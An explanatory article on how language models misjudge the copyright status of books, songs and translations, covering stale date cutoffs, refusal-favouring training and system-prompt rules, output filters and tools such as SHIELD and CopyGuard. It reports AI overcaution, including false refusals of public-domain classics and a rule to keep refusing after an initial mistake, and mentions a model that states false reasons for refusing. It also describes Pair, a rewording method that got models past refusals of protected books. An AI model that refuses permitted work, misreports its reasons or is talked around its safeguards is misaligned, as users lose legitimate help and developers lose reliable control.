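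Models are probably more likely to reproduce Butler's translation than protected ones, because websites copy it so often, but it isn't safe to assume this of every free translation. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that models of similar size from different developers memorised the same book to different degrees, even when the whole book was probably in the training data of each. Larger models generally memorised more, and some had memorised much of *Harry Potter*, which is protected everywhere. A tester therefore has to check each model and each translation separately.

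Mueller and colleagues, who made the main comparison of protected and public-domain books, included only books originally written in English because translations of a book usually differ far more than its editions do. Their matching program tolerated only small variations, so to include the *Odyssey*, they would have needed to store every translation the model might have learned. If they had stored only Butler's, the program would have missed a long passage recited from Wilson's.

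No published test seems to cover this gap. Researchers could ask a model for the same scene in several named translations and compare each reply with all of them. The results would show how often the model quotes the translation it names, and how often it quotes a copyrighted translation under the name of one in the public domain.

### Asking for a new translation

A user who wants an English *Odyssey* without a copyright problem can ask the model for a new translation from the Greek. Only the copyright status of the original then matters, because Wilson's copyright doesn't stop other people from translating Homer.

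Whether someone may publish a new translation of *All Quiet on the Western Front* also depends on the country. Americans have been free to publish one from the German since 2024, and Canadians since 2021. In the UK, translating the novel for publication requires permission from the owner of the original's copyright until the end of 2040. A British user can't avoid needing permission by asking the model to modernise Wheen's English, since the result would be a derivative work of both the translation and the novel.

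A translation that the model presents as new may also contain sentences from earlier translations. Some overlap is harmless, because most translators will turn a short, plain German sentence into nearly the same English, and copyright doesn't protect wording that the original largely determines. A whole paragraph that matches Beals's or Tatar's translation is hard to explain that way, especially if the developers trained the model on their books. If the user pastes the German text into the conversation, the model will start from the right original, but it may still complete a familiar passage with English sentences it has memorised.

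## Why a model's dates fall behind

A model can identify the right translation, recall when it came out and choose the right country's rule, but still give a wrong answer because it has the wrong current year. In the United States, the public domain cutoff moves forward by a year every 1 January. Under the publication-plus-95 rule, every book published in year *Y* − 96 or earlier is in the public domain in year *Y*, which means 1930 or earlier in 2026 and 1931 or earlier in 2027. *Betty Boop and Blondie join Mickey Mouse and Winnie the Pooh* (Dalton, 2026) mentions the 1931 films *Dracula* and *Frankenstein* among the works due to enter the public domain in January 2027.

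The rule's name makes it easy to subtract 95 instead of 96. A model that does so in 2026 gets 1931 and treats that year's books as public domain too early. Someone who relied on that answer in January would be almost a year early, though by December the error shrinks to a few weeks.

### A model from 2023 answers a question in 2026

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or no information. Suppose a model has a mid-2023 cutoff and a user asks it in December 2026 which books Americans may copy. The model would have learned which works are in the public domain from texts such as JD Supra's *Sherlock and Winnie now in the public domain, Mickey Mouse next year* (2023), which reports that works from 1927 have just entered the public domain and describes Tigger as still under copyright.

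If the model repeats that boundary, it will treat every book from 1928, 1929 and 1930 as protected because of its date. Those books include *The House at Pooh Corner*, *A Farewell to Arms* and *The Maltese Falcon*, all of which are in the public domain in the United States.

The table shows how far out other remembered boundaries would be.

| Newest free year, as the model remembers it | When this was correct | Years wrongly treated as protected in December 2026 |
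|---|---|---|
| 1922 ("before 1923") | 1998 to 2018 | 1923 to 1930 |
| 1923 | 2019 | 1924 to 1930 |
| 1927 | 2023 | 1928 to 1930 |
| 1928 | 2024 | 1929 and 1930 |
| 1930 | 2026 | None until 1 January 2027, then 1931 |

This kind of boundary has only moved forward, so an outdated one causes false refusals but not false clearances. A fixed year in a system prompt, such as 1929 in Claude Fable 5.1's, becomes outdated in the same way.

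Under the life-plus-70 rule, the public domain cutoff is an author's year of death, and it moves forward one year each January. In 2023, British readers could freely copy works by authors who had died in 1952 or earlier, and by December 2026 the cutoff is 1955. A model that still uses the 2023 cutoff will refuse to quote Dylan Thomas, who died in 1953 and whose poems entered the public domain in the UK in January 2024.

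### Three causes of an outdated answer

A model may apply the right rule and subtract correctly but start from the wrong year. If it uses 2023 as the current year and subtracts 96, it gets 1927, which is out of date in any later year. This is most likely when nobody has given the model the date, as can happen when a developer uses it through an API.

A model may also have the current date but not use it. It has learned "1927 or earlier" as a fixed fact and repeats it instead of calculating the boundary from the date. An answer that mentions December 2026 and still gives 1927 as the boundary would suggest this.

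Finally, the model may miscalculate. Claude 3 Opus gave a date five years too early for when *A Farewell to Arms* entered the public domain. Its reply doesn't show whether it miscalculated or skipped the calculation and produced a year that fitted the user's remark that the book had recently become free.

A tester could separate the causes by telling the model that the year is 2035, when the boundary will be 1939 if the law stays the same. A model that answers 1939 can do the calculation and was only missing the current date. If it still answers 1927, it is repeating a memorized year, and a year such as 1940 suggests an arithmetic error. Nobody seems to have published this test.

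### Which year a model thinks it is

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested models' sense of the present in two ways. They asked for the current year outright, for example by requesting a story about it. They also gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 2022 there", and checked whether the model was more likely to continue with a past tense or with "is" or "will". The first year in which the past tense lost showed where the model placed the present.

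After training on example conversations, both sizes of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, answered all ten direct prompts by naming 2023 as the current year, which was when their training data ended. The researchers then retrained the smaller model on conversations with every year shifted by the same amount, and the year it named shifted with them. The year a model gives as the current one therefore depends partly on the years in the conversations its developers train it on.

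The researchers also told the smaller model the year in a system prompt, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. A version they had trained to expect such a prompt named the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. Results for other models varied widely and did not improve steadily with size. The largest Qwen3.5 model and two smaller ones always named the stated year. The largest model's tenses matched that year in 53.3% of cases, the highest share in the test, while the two smaller models' tenses matched in only about 1%.

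These results make it more plausible that a model can state today's date correctly and still answer as if it were an earlier year. They are only an analogy, because they concern habits of grammar, while a copyright boundary is a fact. Most of the 351 years were also decades away from the model's training cutoff, so the 1.7% is a poor guide to what happens when the real date is three years after it.

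### Why "before 1923" is so common

The US public domain boundary did not move for twenty-one years. Works from 1922 entered the public domain in January 1998, and that October Congress added twenty years to the copyrights still running. As Duke Law's *The Incredible Shrinking Public Domain* explains, no more copyrights on published works expired until 2019. Throughout that time, library guides and forum answers could correctly give the boundary as "before 1923". Each later boundary has been correct for only one year. Nobody seems to have counted these statements in a training set, but 1923 probably appears as the boundary far more often than any of the years that replaced it.

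Many of the old statements in the training data are still true. For example, the statement that books published in the United States before 1923 are in the public domain there is still correct in December 2026, so a developer who removed false statements would have no reason to remove it. The mistake comes from concluding that everything published later is under copyright.

Duke Law's web page also shows how several dates can end up in one document. Its passage on Sherlock Holmes describes the early stories as published before 1923 and the expiry of the last Holmes copyrights in 2023 as a future event. Elsewhere, the page still gave 1928 in April 2026 as the latest year whose works are certain to be in the public domain, when the right year was 1930.

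Articles that were correct when published have the same effect. In February 2022, IPWatchdog published an article on Winnie-the-Pooh advising that nobody may use Tigger without a licence. The article is still online, but that advice has been wrong in the United States since 1 January 2024. A human reader can check the article's date, but a model may have been trained on the text alone. Without the date, words such as "still", "now" and "next year" don't identify a particular year.

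### When old text outweighs new text

Adding a recent copy of a source to the training data doesn't necessarily bring a model up to date. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well each model they tested predicted the wording of each version. They call the date of the version a model predicted best the model's effective cutoff for that source.

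The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was in mid-2019. Researchers who searched the data found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which contains old copies of Wikipedia articles posted on other websites. The software meant to remove duplicates had missed many copies that differed only slightly.

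Three other groups of models had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training data. The creators of that data had deliberately included the copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on a version without the repeats, its effective cutoff was earlier. The number of copies seems to matter as well as the date of the newest one, so models may keep using an outdated public-domain boundary that people repeated for twenty-one years.

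*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) found that models also give old answers, which doesn't necessarily follow from predicting old wording well. The researchers wrote 20,148 questions about facts that change often, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Meta's Llama 2 had a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers fitted 2019 best. It scored 17.2 out of 100 against the correct answers for 2022, and 55.9 when the researchers accepted answers that were right for any year.

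The score for 2022 rose to 27.4 when the researchers named that year in the prompt and added five examples with answers from it. The model had evidently learned some of the newer answers but did not use them unless prompted. For the same reason, a model could give an old copyright cutoff even if its training data included a newer one, although neither Cheng and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested copyright.

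### How far behind are newer models?

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested later models with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in answer quality. It also asked each model for its cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff given by the developer | Measured drop | Cutoff given by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | August 2023 | January 2023 | 2021 |
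| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | April 2024 |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave a training cutoff almost three years earlier than the one OpenAI states. If a model took September 2021 as the present, it would calculate the public domain boundary as 1925. Claude Sonnet 4's answers got worse in two stages and were less accurate for the last two years before its stated cutoff than for earlier years. The measured cutoff dates are approximate because some models decline questions about recent events that they might have been able to answer.

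The newest models look much better. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, asked models 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from each month between January 2023 and September 2026. They fitted a curve to each model's accuracy and recorded the month in which accuracy reached its lower level. That month matched the developer's stated cutoff for Claude Haiku 5.5 (June 2026) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (March 2026). For GPT-6 Astra, it was June 2026, two months after OpenAI's stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) had already warned that a model's knowledge can run a few months past its stated cutoff.

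The two benchmarks differ partly because they measure different things. Li and colleagues date the end of the decline in accuracy, when the model knows little about new events. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before it reached its lower level.

A model whose training data covers events up to June 2026 may have learned that books from 1930 are in the public domain. That boundary will be correct until the end of 2026 and a year behind after that. Even before then, *FinCutBench* is weak evidence that such a model will get the boundary right. Each of its questions concerns something that became publicly known in a particular month, whereas the copyright boundary changes almost every year and the training data contains the old values along with the new one. Neither benchmark measured how models answer questions about copyright terms.

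### When an old rule frees too much

If a country has lengthened its copyright term, a model that still applies the old law can make the opposite mistake and treat a protected work as public domain. Canada extended its term from life plus 50 years to life plus 70 at the end of 2022. The poet Ezra Pound died in 1972, so a model using the old term will treat his poems as public domain in Canada from 2023 (1972 + 51), twenty years too early.

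Knowing today's date makes this mistake more likely. A model that applies the old copyright term and believes the year is 2022 will treat Pound's poems as protected, which happens to be right. If someone tells it the year is 2026, it will correctly calculate that the old term has expired and wrongly conclude that the poems are in the public domain.

Canada's public domain cutoff will stay at authors who died in 1971 until 2043, much as the American cutoff stood still before 2019. A model that learned the Canadian cutoff in 2022 can repeat it correctly for two decades. If it instead moves the cutoff forward every January, it will wrongly place first Pound's works (he died in 1972) and then Tolkien's (he died in 1973) in the public domain.

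A model could make a similar mistake about the United States if it used the 75-year maximum term that applied before October 1998. In December 2026 it would treat everything published through 1950 as public domain, including *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This mistake is probably rarer than the Canadian one, because much less online text dates from before 1998 than from the years before Canada's change.

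Researchers have begun to study whether models apply the version of a law in force at the relevant time. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) uses published Chinese court judgments, and *LexKairos* (2026) covers when Chinese statutes apply. Both concern Chinese law, so they don't show how often a model would give a Canadian user the old copyright term.

The same problem may arise in more countries. Duke Law reports that Japan has also agreed to move from 50 to 70 years, and that New Zealand has agreed to a longer term in trade deals with the UK and the EU. As of December 2026, New Zealand's term is still life plus 50. Once the longer term takes effect, descriptions of the current law will be out of date, and a model that learned from them may treat works that are still protected as public domain.

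## How training, written rules and filters favour refusal

A model that relies on an outdated date often can't determine whether a book is in the public domain. How it responds depends largely on its developer, and developers face more risk if the model quotes a protected book than if it refuses to quote one in the public domain.

### What each mistake costs the company

Suppose that *p* is the chance that a requested work is still under copyright. Let *L* be what the company loses, on average, when its assistant reproduces a protected work, and *B* what it loses when the assistant refuses a public-domain one. Quoting then has an expected cost of *pL*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Refusing is cheaper when

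*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* ÷ (*L* + *B*).

If *L* is 50 times *B*, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. The ratio of 50 is an illustration, since no company has published its own estimate. The table shows how the threshold changes with the ratio.

| *L* compared with *B* | Refusing is cheaper once *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 50 times | 2.0% |
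| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

Suppose a company receives 100 requests for different books, each with a 3% chance of being protected, and *L* is still 50*B*. If it answers them all, it makes three false clearances on average and loses 150*B*. If it refuses them all, it loses an average of 97*B*, so it is better off refusing even though about 97 of the refusals are wrong.

*B* includes only the company's own loss from a wrong refusal, such as an annoyed customer who goes elsewhere. It mostly excludes users' losses, such as a wasted afternoon or an abandoned play. If including them made *B* five times as large and *L* stayed the same, the threshold would rise from 2% to 9.1%.

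This calculation explains refusals to quote books from the 1920s and 1930s, or obscure books whose dates the model doesn't know. It doesn't explain refusals to quote Dickens, which have a cruder cause. The chance that *A Tale of Two Cities* is under copyright is practically zero, so a company minimising its costs would have its assistant quote the book at any plausible cost ratio.

### The lawsuits behind the caution

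Copyright holders can sue an AI company if its model reproduces protected text, but nobody can sue it because the model declined to recite a public-domain poem. In the United States, a court may award up to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proof of financial loss.

Several lawsuits concern assistants' output as well as their training data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and filed examples of answers that closely matched its articles. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, in a case about the lyrics of nine songs. It held OpenAI, rather than the users who had asked for the lyrics, responsible for what ChatGPT produced. The judgment was open to appeal.

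Anthropic has a more specific reason to be careful with lyrics, because Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued it in October 2023. In January 2025, the judge approved an agreement in which Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing the publishers' lyrics and to apply them to new models. If a Claude model recites a protected song, Anthropic might therefore have to answer to the court as well as to the song's owner.

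Anthropic's best-known settlement, for $1.5 billion in 2025, is weaker evidence about *L*. It came to roughly $3,000 a book for about half a million books, but the authors sued over pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded and did not allege that Claude had reproduced their books for users.

According to Willison, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell also sued Anthropic in 2026 over training on databases of song lyrics. The news broke within days of Anthropic adding a rule on lyrics to a system prompt, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. A rule about a model's answers can't undo its training, but it can keep a company from giving the publishers suing it new examples of reproduced lyrics.

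### How training can teach a model to react to the form of a request

A company that wants its model to stop reciting copyrighted songs might show raters pairs of answers to requests for lyrics, one that recites the song and one that politely declines, and ask them to choose the better one. If raters have a minute for each pair, few will look up when the song came out, so they will tend to choose the refusal for both a 2019 hit and an 1890 ballad.

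Preference training often turns these choices into scores. A common formula makes the chance that raters prefer one answer to another equal to 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*g*), where *g* is the first answer's score minus the second's. If 95% of raters prefer the refusal, *g* is about 2.9. Because nobody checked the dates, *g* is the same for the old ballad as for the new hit. Refusals therefore score higher whenever a user asks for the words of a named song. The developers then train the model towards higher scores, which don't reward it for using the date, even if it can state the date correctly.

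Suppose that 95% of the raters who check the old ballad's date prefer the recitation, and 95% of those who don't check prefer the refusal. If half the raters check, the votes split evenly, *g* is zero, and training pushes the model in neither direction. Under these assumptions, training favours reciting the ballad only if more than half the raters check.

A model that replaces human raters could supply a date faster, but it would make errors of its own. If it uses 1927 as the latest publication year in the public domain, it will reward refusals of requests for songs from 1928 to 1930, and the model in training will learn the same outdated cutoff.

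This account would explain why a model can give a novel's correct date and still refuse it, as Claude 3 Opus did with *Jane Eyre*. It also fits Claude 3 Haiku, which refused every book that Liu and colleagues requested by title. It fits GPT-4o much less well, because that model could mostly tell protected books from public-domain ones, so it evidently learned more in training than the form of a request. This evidence doesn't show what any company's raters did.

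### What developers have published

In 2022, OpenAI published part of the instructions it gave raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The instructions called for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and counted promoting illegal activity as a harm. The published part has no guidance on copyright terms or publication dates. No major developer appears to have published the instructions its raters now follow on copyright, so outsiders can't tell whether raters check dates or are told to.

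The companies have been more open about how they want the finished models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of that behaviour, has included a passage on respecting creators and their intellectual property since the first version in May 2024. The passage gives the example of a request for the lyrics of a song outside the public domain. In the approved answer, the model declines to give the full lyrics and offers a summary. The example implies that the model would treat a song in the public domain differently, but it doesn't explain how the model should determine a song's status or which country's law applies.

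Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, is broader still. The January 2026 version asks Claude to care about creators' rights and not to help infringe them, while recognising that analysis, brief quotation and parody are usually legitimate. It also says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. This implies that *B* is not zero, but the constitution doesn't say how large *B* is for a poem of uncertain date.

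General principles like these allow a model either to quote Dickens or to refuse. Any written guidance specific enough to settle such a case is in rater instructions and system prompts.

### The 1929 rule in Claude Fable 5.1

The most detailed public rule of this kind is in the system prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The rule bans reproducing lyrics, poems and passages of prose "in whole or in part", even the last lines of a work or the chorus of a song, and exempts only lyrics and poems first published before 1929. This is stricter than copyright law, which in many countries lets a reviewer quote a line or two.

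The words "copyright" and "public domain" don't appear in the rule for texts. The model is to go by the type of work and the year.

The year was correct for the United States in 2024, when works from 1928 had just entered the public domain. It was two years out of date when Anthropic published the prompt, and will be three years out of date from 1 January 2027. The exception doesn't cover the lyrics of "Singin' in the Rain" (1929) or "Georgia on My Mind" (1930), although they entered the US public domain in 2025 and 2026 respectively.

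The same prompt contains the information needed to work out the right year. Willison points out that it gives Fable 5.1 the current date, a few lines from the end, and a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. A model that followed the rule to the letter could still decline a request for a work from 1930, even after correctly working out that it is December 2026 and that works from that year are in the public domain.

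The table compares the rule, read literally, with the law in December 2026.

| Work | Under the rule | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Keats, "To Autumn" (1820) | Quote | Free | Free |
| Charles Dickens, *A Tale of Two Cities* (1859) | Decline | Free | Free |
| T. S. Eliot, "The Waste Land" (1922) | Quote | Free | Protected |
| T. S. Eliot, "Ash Wednesday" (1930) | Decline | Free | Protected |

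The rule leads to false refusals of Dickens for both American and British users. It also leads to a false refusal of "Ash Wednesday" for Americans and a false clearance of "The Waste Land" for British users.

One of the prompt's examples of texts that are fine to reproduce, "the Italian libretto of a Puccini aria", has the same weakness. Giovacchino Forzano wrote the words of "O mio babbino caro", perhaps Puccini's most famous aria, for an opera first performed in 1918. The text is in the public domain in the United States, but Forzano died in 1970, so under the life-plus-70 rule it is protected in Italy until the end of 2040. An Italian user who asked for it would still be given it.

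Specifying "Italian" in that example is a sensible precaution, because an English version of the libretto could be much newer. The rule is less clear about other translations. For Emily Wilson's *Odyssey*, a model should use the date of the translation rather than the date of Homer's poem, but the rule doesn't specify this.

Verse plays are another doubtful case. The prompt lets the model quote poems, such as a Shakespeare sonnet, but not passages from books, and a speech from *Hamlet* could count as either.

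### When the model is unsure, and when the user objects

Fable 5.1 is instructed to rely on its own knowledge of a work's date "rather than the person's say-so", and to decline when it is unsure. Both instructions favour refusal. A user may have the first edition of an obscure 1911 poem and read out the title page, but the model is still supposed to rely on its own knowledge, which may include nothing about the poem.

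The prompt doesn't specify how much doubt counts as "unsure". If a 2% chance of being wrong is enough, the rule is close to the threshold in the earlier illustration, and the model will decline to quote many poems that it correctly believes are in the public domain. If the chance must reach 40%, the model will quote most of them. Language models are also not necessarily good at judging how sure they are.

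The model is also to keep declining narrower or reworded versions of a request for the rest of the conversation once it has refused. Anthropic evidently wants to stop people from extracting a song one line at a time. But the instruction could also make a mistaken first refusal permanent. Claude 3 Opus quoted *A Tale of Two Cities* only because a user asked whose permission it needed and the model reconsidered. A model that followed the 2026 rule strictly would have to hold its ground. (One could also read the exception for old poems as overriding the instruction to keep declining, and the wording doesn't rule that out.)

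Anthropic reports in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, that Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models with system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false. The lyrics rule doesn't ask for false statements, but a model with this tendency might still explain a refusal by saying that a 1930 poem is under copyright, when the real reason is that its instructions don't let it quote the poem. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

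### The case for a fixed year

A fixed year makes the rule simple to apply. The model only has to recall one date and compare it with another, without working out whether the copyright was renewed, when the author died or where the user is.

It is also hard to argue a model out of a refusal. Claude 3 Opus did agree when a user told it that *A Farewell to Arms* had recently entered the public domain, but the same claim about a song from 1965 could have led it to wrongly treat the song as free to use. Ignoring what users say about dates protects a model against this mistake, and a company that has been sued over lyrics several times has good reason to want that protection.

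An outdated US boundary causes only false refusals, so Anthropic could leave the rule unchanged for ten years without causing any false clearances in the United States, provided the model recalls the dates correctly. A rule that made the model calculate the boundary would avoid more false refusals but would fail whenever the model got the year or the subtraction wrong.

These are good arguments for having a fixed year and for distrusting users' claims, but they don't explain why the exception leaves out prose. A novel from 1859 is no harder to date than an ode from 1820, and users can't argue about it any more effectively. Perhaps the drafters were thinking of lyrics because of the lawsuits and added books and articles without considering old ones. Or they may have meant the exception to cover prose and expected the model to infer this from the examples. Leaving out every novel, essay and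 short story in the public domain is a much larger loss than missing two years of songs and poems.

### Drawings and stories under the same prompt

For pictures, the prompt uses a different test. It tells Fable 5.1 not to reproduce particular artworks, book covers or product designs, including in drawings made with code, but it allows "public-domain works". This exception names no year, so it can't become outdated as the other one has, but the model has to work out for itself what is in the public domain, with all the difficulties that involves.

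The part about characters is stricter. It forbids the model to draw a known character "at all", even in a new pose or style, because "a character is protected on its own". This is legally true of Sonic the Hedgehog, the prompt's main example, but not of the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse, which any American may draw. The two instructions conflict here because Mickey is a known character and a brand figure, but *Steamboat Willie* is a public-domain work. A model could reasonably follow either instruction.

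The prompt does handle one difficulty well by stating that a studio's modern redesign of a public-domain work is not itself in the public domain. A model needs this distinction to tell Shepard's Pooh from Disney's.

The prompt restricts copying far more than adapting. It describes Fable 5.1 as "happy to write creative content involving fictional characters", with no condition about copyright. The model may therefore write a new story about a character from a novel published last year, although that story could be an unauthorised derivative work. On a literal reading of the prompt, it may not quote a paragraph by Dickens. A user who received both the story and the refusal would learn little from them about which works are in the public domain.

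### Did the rule begin with Fable 5.1?

Willison compared Anthropic's published prompts and found that the rule was added after the one for Fable 5. The restriction may be older, though. According to Analytics Vidhya's summary in *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt*, a leaked, unofficial copy of a longer Fable 5 prompt already limited quotations from any source to fewer than 15 words and banned reproducing lyrics, poems or full paragraphs.

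If the leaked copy is genuine, Anthropic had written such rules before the news of the Sony and Warner Chappell suit, and the September prompt either moved an existing restriction into the published text or extended it. That would weaken Willison's inference about timing, but the suit could still have prompted the stricter wording. It is unclear from the summary whether the older limit applied outside web search, because the summary describes it alongside instructions for web search, where the usual concern is that a model will copy from pages it has just opened.

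The refusal instructions for Claude Opus 5 don't contain the rule, so it is not a company-wide standard. In the prompts of 30 October and 9 November 2026, Anthropic tells Opus 5 to help by default and to decline only where there is "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". A request for the first page of a Victorian novel is very unlikely to pose such a risk.

Opus 5 may answer a request sent to Fable if safeguards for subjects such as cybersecurity flag it. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Requests for poems shouldn't normally trigger the switch, but anyone comparing answers needs to check which model wrote them.

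Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 by 9 November, and it is unclear whether that model has the same rule. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) notes that models and products keep changing, so a tester in December 2026 can't assume that the September wording still applies to Claude.

### Filters that match text but not its status

Training and system prompts influence what a model writes, while an output filter checks the text afterwards. The simplest filters have an index of existing texts cut into short runs of words. They compare each new stretch of the answer with the index, and stop or hide the answer once the match is long enough. They don't take into account whether the matched text is under copyright unless someone has added that information to the index.

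Google documents a filter of this sort for its Gemini models. When a developer uses Gemini through its API, generation can stop with the code "RECITATION" if the output is too close to existing material. Google advises developers to make the prompt more distinctive or raise the temperature setting, which makes the model's word choice more random. Neither step depends on whether the matched text is under copyright.

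The advice to raise the temperature makes sense for someone who wants original writing and got a copied paragraph by accident, but it doesn't help someone who wants a Keats ode word for word. A higher temperature may get the answer past the filter by introducing errors into the poem.

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, offers a similar optional filter. It checks a suggestion together with the surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, and hides the suggestion if it matches public code on GitHub. The filter treats all matches the same, although much of that public code has a licence that lets anyone reuse it on conditions that are easy to meet, and some has been given to the public domain.

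Such filters probably stop public-domain classics more often than other books, because copies of the classics are all over the web and a filter's index is likely to include them. A protected novel that the model has barely memorized may pass, because the model's garbled version doesn't match any text in the index. This may partly explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro refused some classics but no protected books in 2024.

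A company could index only protected works. That would avoid blocking the classics, but the company would have to remove works every January as their copyrights expired, and keep separate lists for different countries. A filter loaded with a music publisher's catalogue in 2024 and never updated would still block songs from 1929 and 1930 in the United States, where their copyrights have since expired. The company would also need to separate old text from new additions. A modern annotated edition of *Pride and Prejudice*, indexed whole, would cause the filter to block Austen's text along with the notes.

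Anthropic's classifiers work differently. They can send Claude an "ip_reminder" during a conversation, but Claude still writes the answer. According to the published prompts, Anthropic never sends reminders that loosen Claude's restrictions. This is a sensible defence against users who forge such messages, but it means Anthropic can use a reminder to make Claude more cautious about a poem and not to tell it that the poem is in the public domain.

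The errors of the three layers also add up. A user gets the passage only if the trained model produces it, the system prompt permits it and the filter lets it through. If each layer wrongly stopped 5% of requests for public-domain texts, independently of the others, about 86% would get through (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). The assistant would then refuse or cut off about one request in seven, even though the team responsible for each layer could consider its own 5% acceptable.

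## Ways to make the judgement more reliable

A remedy for one step of the judgement does little for the others. Telling a model the date won't help if it mistakes Wilson's translation of the *Odyssey* for Butler's, and a complete list of copyrights won't help a model whose instructions forbid it to quote prose. Researchers have tested only a few remedies, mostly on protected works, so the case for the rest is based largely on reasoning.

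### SHIELD looks up the status on the web

A status check looks up or calculates a work's copyright status instead of relying on the model's memory. Liu and colleagues built one into SHIELD, the tool their paper is named after.

A detector first compares the user's request with a store of texts, checking for matching titles, authors and short overlapping runs of words. If it finds a match, a verifier looks for the book on Project Gutenberg, a free library of public-domain e-books, and treats any book it finds there as in the public domain. Otherwise it asks Perplexity, a language model with web search, and saves the reply for later requests. If the verifier finds that the work is protected, a guide adds an instruction telling the model not to copy it, with examples showing that the model may still answer questions about the book.

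On the 20 books with split status, the eight models refused between 0% and 70% of requests without SHIELD and between 82.5% and 100% with it. Twelve of those books are in the US public domain as of December 2026, so a model that refused requests for all 20 would be wrong about those 12 for an American user.

Six of the eight models refused every request. This is odd, because the twenty titles include Somerset Maugham's *Of Human Bondage* (1915) and Max Beerbohm's *Zuleika Dobson* (1911), which are both on Project Gutenberg. A verifier that worked as described should have cleared them. Liu and colleagues checked the status of their titles by hand, so they may have bypassed the lookup in this test, but they don't explain the result.

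SHIELD had no effect on public-domain texts. The five proprietary models refused them exactly as often with it as without it, and Claude 3 Haiku still refused 75% of them. SHIELD's detector held a store of copyrighted texts, so a request for Dickens matched nothing and the verifier never had to judge a public-domain book.

The experiment with false copyright notices, in which three models refused 64% to 100% of public-domain books, doesn't contradict this. The researchers deliberately triggered SHIELD's guide for every book, so those rates only suggest how often the models would refuse a public-domain book that the verifier had wrongly flagged.

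To reduce false refusals, a tool also has to act when a work is in the public domain. Liu and colleagues tried Pair, a method in which one model rewords a request until another complies. It cut Claude 3 Haiku's refusals of public-domain books from 100% to 15%. They suggest using it only for works that the verifier has cleared. This restriction is necessary because Pair also cut refusals of protected books from 100% to 22%. SHIELD's guide adds nothing when a work is in the public domain, and a developer could first try the simpler step of having it tell the model the work's status and the reason for it.

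### CopyGuard asks for a single answer

*Bridging the Copyright Gap* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CopyGuard, a similar tool for models that can read images. It deals with cases such as a user uploading a photographed page and asking the model to repeat or translate it.

CopyGuard first checks the page for a copyright notice and treats the text as protected if it finds one. This step alone can cause false refusals, because a printed notice remains after the copyright expires, and publishers also put notices on reprints of public-domain works such as Jane Austen's novels.

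If there is no notice, CopyGuard searches the web for the source of the text and asks a version of DeepSeek-R1 with web search about the text's copyright status. The model is asked to answer 1 for "In copyright" or 0 for "Public domain", and to give one expiry date and the relevant law. The prompt doesn't specify a country, and the model isn't asked to name one. *The Murder at the Vicarage* is in the public domain in the United States but in copyright in the UK, so either answer is wrong in one of those countries. SHIELD's prompt to Perplexity also leaves out the country.

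With CopyGuard, all twelve models refused more requests to copy protected material. Gemini 2.0's average refusal rate rose from 0.6% to 61.6%, and Claude 3.7's from 6.7% to 63.7%. But a verifier that labelled everything as protected would have done just as well on this test, because all the material was protected. Xu and colleagues don't report how often the verifier was right.

A test of CopyGuard on 80 interactions with free material found no refusals. The published table gives this result for one small model, LLaVA-1.5 7B, which also refused none of the requests without CopyGuard. Even if the 80 interactions were independent and typical, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 3.7% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

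Both tools also rely on a language model that reads web pages, so an outdated article or one that covers only American law can mislead them.

### What the records can settle

A verifier would do better with reliable records, but nobody keeps an official database of public-domain works (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*). The U.S. Copyright Office's catalogue lists registrations rather than current copyright status. According to Liu and colleagues, it also doesn't clearly separate original works from later editions.

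HathiTrust, a digital library of scanned books from research libraries, comes closer, with a rights database that gives each volume a status and the reason for it. California Digital Library's *HathiTrust Rights Assignment* (2018) lists codes for public domain, in copyright and undetermined, and a separate code, "pdus", for some works from outside the United States. HathiTrust's *Copyright & Access* describes a category of works that are free to view only in the United States, which CopyGuard's 1 or 0 can't represent.

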